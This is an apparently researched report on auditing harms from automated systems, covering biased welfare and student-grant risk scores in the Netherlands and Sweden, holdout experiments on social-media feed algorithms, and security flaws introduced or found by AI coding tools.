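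Staff widened the gap when they selected students. Among students already scored as high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. The auditors found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that work instructions could have had this effect. For example, staff did not visit student houses but did look for students registered with relatives. Switching off only the score would probably have left much of the bias.

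In 2014, visits found misuse in 38.9% of the cases DUO's method selected, compared with 3.6% of a random sample, which DUO could cite as evidence that the method worked. But the random samples of 2014 and 2017 covered only 387 and 293 students and contained about 25 cases of misuse in total, too few to tell whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. Officials found more misuse among these students, but they had also checked them far more often.

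The State has since accepted liability, and DUO is reversing all the fines and repayment demands that resulted from these checks, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). The ministry and DUO are working on a new way to check grants.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used the case to try out an audit that needs no data on origin. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters to find those the system treats differently, then tests the differences on data it has set aside. It found three clusters among the students of 2014. In the first, 50% of students had a high-risk label, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. The researchers then used the group totals to estimate that 41% of students in the first cluster had a non-European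 background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

This is useful for deciding where to look, but the result is less impressive than it seems. The software sorted students by the same three criteria that DUO used to score them, so it was almost bound to find clusters with different scores. The data from Statistics Netherlands were still needed to show who was in each cluster.

### Welfare checks in Rotterdam and Sweden

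Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The city suspended it in 2021, after its own court of audit had warned of biased results. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an outside audit in 2023. The city had given the journalists the model and its code, and had accidentally included the training data, so they could change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised it. The journalists could not measure how often the model was wrong because they had no record of which flagged people had broken the rules.

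In Sweden, Lighthouse had data on outcomes but not the model itself. Försäkringskassan introduced its machine-learning system in 2013 and used it to check parents who claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. The table shows each group's rate divided by its comparison group's rate, based on Lighthouse's analysis of the 2017 data.

| Group and comparison group | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
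|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree and degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence of bias is strongest for women. The random sample showed that they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model flagged them more often and was right less often when it did. For people with a foreign background, the measures of bias conflict, as they did over COMPAS. Those who had made no mistake faced a much higher risk of investigation, but investigators also found mistakes in a larger share of this group's flagged cases. The random sample also showed that people with a foreign background made up a larger share of those flagged than of those who had made mistakes.

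The ratios are large, but the risks are small, since the model selected only about one in 190 applicants. The data date from 2017, and the agency refused to release anything newer. Lighthouse never saw the model's inputs, so it could not test them for proxies.

When ISF concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, Försäkringskassan questioned whether ISF's tests were an accepted method. In 2024 the agency did not dispute Lighthouse's figures, but argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That argument is hard to accept because the agency's investigations can delay money that parents are entitled to.

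The agency had also designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step only if its share of the people flagged is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could flag about seven women for every two men and still pass this step.

Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025, and Försäkringskassan stopped using the system during the inspection. The authority then closed the case because the risk had ended, without ruling on whether the system was lawful. Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly that it had stopped so that it could assess whether the system complied with the EU's AI Act. It has no plans to restart the system because it now receives absence data directly from employers.

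Discovery took about five years, from 2013 to ISF's report in 2018. The system then ran for another seven years, though the agency could have switched it off at any time. The wider risk of discrimination in agencies' decisions may also remain. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, and its *Neglected preventive work to counteract ethnic discrimination in decision-making* (2026) concluded that agencies do too little to identify and prevent this risk.

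### When data on race arrive late

Even an operator that records race may not have the data when an auditor needs them. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of 5.3 million adult patients at American primary care practices. Every patient's race eventually appeared in the data, but for 73% of them it arrived late, and for more than half it took at least 60 days.

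The researchers then reconstructed what an auditor would have seen at different times. They calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group among 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. At the end of the quarter, the data included race for only 59% of the patients. The researchers repeated the calculation as more records arrived, without changing anything else.

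The early figures were usually too low, because patients whose race data arrived late tended to be older and sicker. For one diabetes test, the first estimate for Hispanic patients was 5.6 percentage points below the final one. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, updated data for the same quarter showed a gap of more than five points.

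Waiting three years would have reduced the average error to below 0.1 points, but it would also have added three years to the discovery lag. Auditors probably don't need to wait to find large disparities, because the initial average error of about two points nationally would not hide a gap as big as DUO's. At individual practices, however, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points, so an early audit of a single clinic could easily mislead. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that a provider could exploit the delay to get a more favourable result.

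When race data are missing, auditors sometimes estimate race from a person's name and address. In one study of medical care, this method identified Hispanic patients well and Native American patients poorly. It made estimates of each group's outcomes more accurate on average, but significantly improved comparisons between groups for only three of the six outcomes. An auditor comparing a risk score's error rates by race would face the same difficulty, though the study did not examine risk scores. It also left out the roughly 11% of patients whose race never became available.

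### Whether a statistical disparity says much about harm

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that comparing a score's results across groups is too limited a test, because an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. An audit that compares groups cannot detect an injustice that affects everyone equally. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, he argues, courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed, based on a score that defendants could hardly challenge.

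He also thinks such audits can protect bad products. A hiring tool could treat men and women identically and still be worthless. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether it can predict job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video greatly raised the candidate's score.

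The Dutch childcare case gives this objection some support, because the recovery rule ruined families regardless of the model's error rates. Narayanan still accepts fairness measures as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, but he objects to treating them as targets. The comparison of scores in DUO's audit served as a diagnostic by leading the auditors to the larger disparity in staff selection, and the government is now reversing the decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided much of the problem by measuring illness. Försäkringskassan's fairness test is a better example of what worries Narayanan, since an agency can pass it without changing anything.

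An audit also cannot by itself compel an operator to change a system. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies alongside work by journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some of these audits led to consequences for the system or its operator.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Auditors of language models often need no special access. They can submit job applications that differ only in the applicant's name to a publicly available model and compare the scores. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this method with about 361,000 invented résumés and five models. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower than comparable White men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by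 one to three percentage points.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a different pattern when they added realistic details to language models' hiring instructions, such as a company description and a demand to accept only the best 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed the difference.

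Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, but the disagreement between the studies still shows that the direction of the bias can depend on the instructions as well as the model. Researchers can run this kind of test on the day a model comes out, without waiting years for outcomes, but the results apply to the instructions they wrote. To find out how a particular employer's system treats applicants, they would need the employer's instructions and settings, which it has no more reason to release than Försäkringskassan had.

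## Finding what recommender systems have done to their users

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. Auditors could test the Swedish and Dutch risk scores by counting people whom officials had wrongly checked, but any harm from a recommender is likely to build up over a huge number of small choices. Researchers therefore look for it by comparing people who have the system with similar people who don't, which is difficult on a platform where almost everyone has it.

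### How a recommender learns from engagement

On most large platforms, the recommender consists of machine-learning models that learn from users' engagement with items, such as clicks, likes and comments. The system gathers candidate posts and estimates how likely the user is to take each action on each post. It multiplies these probabilities by weights the company has set, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top of the feed.

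In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. An angry political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 and comes first. If the company cut the weight of a comment to 4, the photo would come first, with 0.24 to the post's 0.21.

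The user's reaction then becomes training data. If she replies to the angry post, the system raises its estimates for similar posts and shows her more of them. It gets no reactions to posts it never showed her, so its estimates may not reflect that she would have preferred something else.

Engagement is also a poor proxy for what people value. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Zuckerberg called this pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues disagree, because a feed that ranks by engagement also rewards people for producing such posts.

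### Why the effects are hard to see

Suppose a feed makes its users slightly more hostile to the other political party, by 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's survey answers spread around the average). If the answers follow a bell curve and 10% of users already counted as very hostile, about 10.5% will afterwards. On a platform with 100 million users, that is roughly 530,000 more people, none of whom can tell that the feed was the cause.

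Trends over time don't settle what recommender systems have done to their users. Affective polarization, for example, is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap has grown in the United States by about 0.6 points a year on a 100-point scale for four decades, so the growth began long before social media. Comparing heavy users with light users is also unreliable, because people who are already angry or lonely may spend more time online.

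### Twitter's holdout group

The best way around these problems is a holdout group that the operator chooses at random when the system starts. When Twitter introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of its users worldwide on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This group never had the personalised version, and it included nearly two million accounts that were active every day.

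*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users on the personalised timeline. It measured how many people in each group saw posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means a post reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means it reached twice as large a share of the personalised group as of the other.

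In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the gap was not statistically significant. The algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

When the researchers looked at politicians individually, however, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 10% of chronological users and 20% of personalised users. If one party's politicians reach the same chronological users but different personalised users, the party reaches 10% of chronological users and 40% of personalised users. If the other party's politicians never share an audience, it reaches 20%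 of chronological users and 40% of personalised users.

The holdout group was not completely isolated from the algorithm, because its members saw posts shared by people who had the personalised timeline. Huszár and colleagues think this made the measured differences between the groups too small. Twitter also used those differences to improve its ranking, so the system under test kept changing. The study measured what people saw but did not test whether it changed their opinions.

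### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, measured opinions as well. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of consenting adults in the United States a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content.

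Their opinions hardly changed. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports no significant effect on polarization, knowledge of the election or turnout. Two related Facebook experiments also found no significant effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

These results are good evidence against a large effect within three months, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the feed experiment could reliably detect only changes in polarization of at least about 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' friends also kept their algorithmic feeds and went on sharing what they found there. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* makes a more basic objection, that the experiments do not test whether ranking by engagement encourages people to produce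 divisive content. Changing one user's feed has almost no effect on what politicians and journalists post.

Another problem with the comparison is that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithmic feed during the experiment, intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around this time. The original study had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Adjusting for the 24% fall gives an estimate of only about 22% less under the ordinary algorithm. This is a rough guide at best, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the fall covered only part of the experiment.

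The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but it did not report the emergency changes. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two researchers from the project, agreed that companies have too much power over access to data but rejected the claim that industry partners had controlled the coding of variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* returned to the emergency changes and objected that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned them. This is the more serious objection for the feed experiment because the changes probably made the two feeds more alike in some respects, which would make an effect on opinions harder to find.

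### Turning X's algorithm on and off

None of these studies could show whether an algorithm's effects persist after someone switches it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues come closer to an answer in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's involvement. They paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

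Before the study, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

| Result after about seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
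| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on made participants' opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Turning it off changed the index by 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second comparison had three times as many people as the first, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference. Neither change affected polarization or party loyalty. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

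The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm introduced people to accounts that they then followed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these posts keep arriving after the algorithm is turned off. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. When the researchers checked participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study, those of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological setting. People who turned the algorithm off showed no comparable change in whom they followed.

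This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. No participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again, so the evidence that the effect persists comes from comparing two different sets of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the two sets could also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see. The evidence on followed accounts is also thin. Of about 550 people in the first comparison whose accounts the researchers could check, roughly 33 in one group and 22 in the other followed a conservative account. A more direct test would be to turn the algorithm on and off for the same people, then ask a random half of them to unfollow the accounts they had added.

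Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the explanation. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, and leaving a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. A similar 2020 experiment found a drop in support for Trump, but the drop did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

If the explanation is right, shutting down a feed algorithm would protect new users but do little for existing ones. The operator would also have to deal with the accounts existing users already follow, for example by showing them which ones they found through recommendations and offering to unfollow those accounts.

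### Changing the feed from the user's browser

Researchers outside a company can also use a browser extension to reorder the posts in a feed after the platform has sent them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X with 1,256 people for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. On a 100-degree scale, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party when the extension moved these posts down, and 2.5 degrees colder when it added more of them. Both estimates are imprecise, and the final survey came the day after the experiment, too soon to show whether the change lasted.

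Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 adults to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as a ranking that favoured posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees and the study's index of polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. Support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

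The result agrees with Piccardi's, but the evidence is not strong. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and the last survey had 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts had distorted the comparison. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. A platform-wide change might have a larger effect, as Stray and colleagues expect, because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post, but a browser extension can't test this.

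### Staggered rollouts and internal documents

When a company introduces a system in one region before another, researchers can compare how the two regions change in the meantime. Suppose a video app adds personalised recommendations in Denmark in January and in Norway in July. If loneliness rises by two points in Denmark over those six months and by half a point in Norway, the estimated effect is 1.5 points. This method can pick up effects that spread between friends or change what creators produce, because everyone in Denmark gets the system at once. But something else that happened in Denmark that spring could explain some of the difference. The comparison also ends in July, when Norway gets the system, so it would miss harm that takes three years to build up.

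Internal documents are weaker evidence of an effect but better evidence of what a company knew. Zuckerberg's note shows that by 2018 Facebook had seen the link between engagement and posts that nearly broke its rules. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by Facebook employees that the company dropped its 2020 emergency measures for the sake of growth. Such documents can help date a first warning, but they rarely show how much harm followed, and outsiders see only those that a company publishes or an employee leaks.

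### Well-being, teenagers and chatbots

For adults, these experiments give some support to the view that feed algorithms have little or no effect on mental health. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in life satisfaction in either direction, and Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being after several months. In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the difference was no longer significant in the final survey.

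However, everyone in these experiments could keep using the platform. If a platform harms people by keeping them awake, both groups may lose the same amount of sleep, and comparing them will not reveal the harm.

The results are even less informative about teenagers, whose mental health is at the centre of several lawsuits against platforms. The Meta, Stray and Piccardi experiments recruited only adults, and the average participant in the X experiment was about 50. If a feed lowered the well-being of 2% of teenagers by half a standard deviation and left the rest unaffected, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, which every experiment described here would have missed. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms by default give minors a feed designed for their long-term benefit, or one without personalisation if the platform doesn't know enough to design it. This is a reasonable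 precaution while the size of the harm is uncertain.

Chatbots that people use for months are harder to study, because each conversation is different and outsiders can't rearrange it with a browser extension. A company could run an experiment to find out whether its assistant isolates users or attracts people who are already isolated. It could withhold a feature, such as memory of past conversations, from a random sample of new users, then survey those with and without the feature after six and twelve months.

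### Setting up a holdout group

The size of a holdout group depends on the smallest effect the operator wants to find. For two groups of equal size, a common rule of thumb is:

people needed in each group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

A study needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, like the one on X, at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of 0.03 requires about 17,800 people in each group, and an effect of 0.01 requires 160,000. If the comparison group is far larger than the holdout group, the holdout group needs only half as many people, or about 8,900 for an effect of 0.03.

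These figures count only people who answer the survey. If only one in twenty does, the operator must hold out about 178,000 users to detect an effect of 0.03. That is less than 0.2% of a platform with 100 million users, but 18% of a platform with one million. A small operator may have to settle for detecting only larger effects, or share a study with others. Any operator that wants separate results for teenagers needs enough teenagers in the holdout group.

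Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms run holdout experiments continuously, for at least 12 months each, and publish the results after an independent audit. The X experiment suggests that the timing of a holdout matters as much as its length. If an operator creates a holdout group years after launch by turning the system off for existing users, the system's effects on them may persist. The operator may then find no difference and wrongly conclude that the system is harmless. It should instead hold out people who have never used the system, such as a random share of each year's new users. It should also keep surveying people who leave, since those harmed most may leave first.

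Both groups should get the same protection against fraud, spam and illegal content. A holdout group can still be worse off. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer. The operator should therefore decide in advance what result would end the experiment, and have someone outside the product team watch for it. Users should be able to opt out, and surveys about mental health need consent, including a parent's consent for a child. The operator should record every change to the ranking, so that an emergency measure doesn't alter the comparison unnoticed.

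The main cost of a holdout group is lost advertising revenue. If a platform earns €20 a year from each of 100 million users, and a 1% holdout group brings in 20% less, the loss is €4 million out of €2 billion. The operator also has to pay to keep the old version running. It may lose less if it compares its ranking with a well-designed alternative instead of a chronological feed. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased their time on X by 0.32.

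## Finding and fixing flaws in code that AI wrote

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Devin use language models to write or change code on a developer's instructions. Once a developer accepts the code, it becomes part of the program's files and keeps running whether or not anyone still uses the assistant. Switching off a recommender stops it from choosing posts, but switching off a coding assistant only prevents new flaws and leaves the existing ones in the program.

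### One flaw on its way to users

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Copilot introduced into data-formulator, an open-source program from Microsoft. Copilot added a function that built a database query by inserting a table name supplied by the user. An attacker could have put their own commands in that name and read data they had no right to see, an attack called SQL injection. The flaw stayed in the project's repository for several weeks until the maintainer rewrote the query.

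Switching off Copilot during those weeks would not have changed the query. The maintainer's fix changed only Microsoft's repository, but open-source code often spreads through forks, which are separate copies that others develop themselves, and through pasting. A hospital with a fork would get the fix only if someone there imported it, and a software firm that had pasted the function into its billing program might not know where the function came from.

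Code can spread even further as a dependency, a component that other programs rely on. Billions of devices use the cryptography library wolfSSL, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced, traces a flaw in wolfSSL to Devin. The flaw affects only certain chips, and an attacker needs physical access to exploit it, so most of those devices are probably safe. But the makers of the vulnerable devices have to get a corrected version onto each one.

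Coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks, can also copy flaws from one part of a project to another. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested them on tasks that included adding a new application to a repository with existing ones. The agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure. When asked to explain their choices, they cited code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases, although they recognised the vulnerability in 69.9%. Instructions to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. A team that switches to a better assistant may therefore keep getting the old one's mistakes until it fixes the existing code.

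### How many flaws assistants add, and how many remain

Liu and colleagues examined 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in public code repositories on GitHub. They ran static analysis, which checks code for known faulty patterns without running it, on the files before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to the assistant only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed.

| Type of issue | Example | Issues introduced | Share |
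|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell (makes code harder to maintain) | A variable that nothing uses | 432,748 | 89.3% |
| Correctness | A variable that nobody defined | 28,931 | 6.0% |
| Security | A file path that an attacker could redirect | 22,687 | 4.7% |
| Total | | 484,366 | 100% |

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. The researchers found 6,699 repositories with commits from any of 29 AI tools, and 6,412 of these had commits from the five assistants. The results come from the 6,299 repositories that remained after they removed cases they could not analyse.

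The researchers could track 464,900 of the issues to the latest version of the code, and 22.7% were still there. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers fix most issues early or not at all, although the two groups also come from different periods of a fast-changing technology. For example, in December 2024 Devin added a web request without a time limit to a search tool, so the program could wait forever for a reply. The flaw was still there more than a year later.

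The security issues came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the total, in 1,643 repositories. The assistants introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, but they fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced. Many of the security issues are risky patterns that nobody could exploit in the current version. The 22.7% figure covers all types of issue, so it mostly reflects untidy code. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm.

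Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human sample would contain AI-written code. Their figures therefore don't show whether a team that stopped using its AI assistant would introduce fewer flaws. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that studies which test assistants on set security tasks also typically lack a matched human baseline.

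Studies that compare AI-written code with human-written code have reached different conclusions. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI needed more follow-up changes than human ones, while differences in security depended on the programming language. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had written that commit 0.33 times as often as its share of all commits would predict, and the figures for two other agents were 0.38 and 0.56. This is evidence against AI commits causing more bugs, but it is indirect, because the commit before a fix may not have caused the bug and the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed.

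### Tracing a published vulnerability back to an AI tool

According to its methods page, the Vibe Security Radar collects public advisories, which are notices about known vulnerabilities, and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. It then uses git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, a language model assesses whether the commit introduced the vulnerability. The same tracing can show when a flaw was introduced, as researchers have done for bugs in the Linux kernel.

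For the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, the Radar linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools and rated 43 of them critical or high. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the monthly number rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The number would rise this way if AI tools wrote more code, even if the quality of that code stayed the same.

The Radar's total is almost certainly too low. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no signature, and developers can delete the signatures that other tools leave. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, gave Infosecurity Magazine the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. Its developers rely heavily on AI tools but have removed most of the signatures, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases. Extrapolating from such projects, he estimates that the true number across open-source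 software is five to ten times the Radar's count, or roughly 400 to 700. The Radar also can't trace advisories that come without a fix, and only 24% of the 46,831 it scanned had one.

Some of the 78 may also be wrong. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) explains that tools that trace a fix back through the lines it changes struggle to identify the commit that introduced a vulnerability. Claude Code appears most often, but Zhao says this is mostly because it always leaves a signature, so the count doesn't show which assistant is safest.

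### AI models that find old flaws

AI models also find flaws, including ones that people missed for decades. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, an effort to use the model to secure important software. Anthropic's staff gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw and ran the program to test for it. A second run of the model then checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.

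*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each range but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so extreme that a calculation overflowed and two contradictory conditions both appeared true. The system would then write to an invalid memory address and crash. The model found the flaw during a thousand runs that together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

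The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Automated testing and human reviewers had missed it since then. Such flaws are difficult to trace because a tool that follows the history of the faulty line could identify the 2003 commit, the 2010 commit or neither as the source. People wrote both flaws long before coding assistants existed, so long delays in finding software flaws are not specific to AI.

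When Carlini and colleagues published their account, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. The table compares later figures for open-source projects from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. The May figures come from a post on the security site Openwall (2026) that quotes the dashboard, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
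|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported more than six vulnerabilities for every one that maintainers patched. In November, it also had a much longer list of 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, most of which nobody outside the company had reviewed.

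In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows before it publishes details, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers are overloaded, with some having asked the company to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains the backlog from May. Even if all 629 patches were for vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some may not need one, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the May reports without an independent check, at the maintainers' request.

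Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic expected people to trust data it would not release. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger about five months into the project and found 202 fixed vulnerabilities, while the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count. He disputes the number and severity of the findings but agrees that AI tools are valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

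### Whether finding can keep up with writing

Nobody has measured how many flaws AI adds and removes in the same set of projects. The available evidence suggests the answer depends on who has to fix the flaws.

Large companies seem to be keeping up well. Oracle's July 2026 update patched 1,449 vulnerabilities, compared with 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Anthropic reports that businesses used one of its tools to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which it attributes largely to their fixing their own code. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published in July 2026, about five times the record before Mythos Preview. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the rise in reported vulnerabilities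 to scrutiny of projects that few people had examined before, so such increases don't mean that software is getting worse.

Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have limited capacity to fix flaws. In an invented example, a project has 200 hidden flaws, its coding assistant adds six a month, and its two maintainers can patch four a month. A model finds all 200 in a week, but the number of flaws still grows by two a month, and an attacker with a similar model can now find them too. If the maintainers instead scan new code before merging it and reject five of the six new flaws, the number falls by three a month. For such a project, checking new code for flaws could do more good than finding more old ones.

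There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting the backlog. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI had helped to discover (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. But evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw becomes public, and the leading bug-finding models had been running for only a few months.

### How to repair the code

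A team that wants to repair AI-written code should mark it before anyone finds a flaw, by recording in each commit which tool and model version helped to write it. If a model turns out to make a particular mistake, the team can check that model's commits first. This fails when developers remove the marks or use a tool that leaves none. A mark on a whole commit also doesn't show which lines a person later edited. Zhao's group is trying to recognise AI-written code by its style, which might help with unmarked code.

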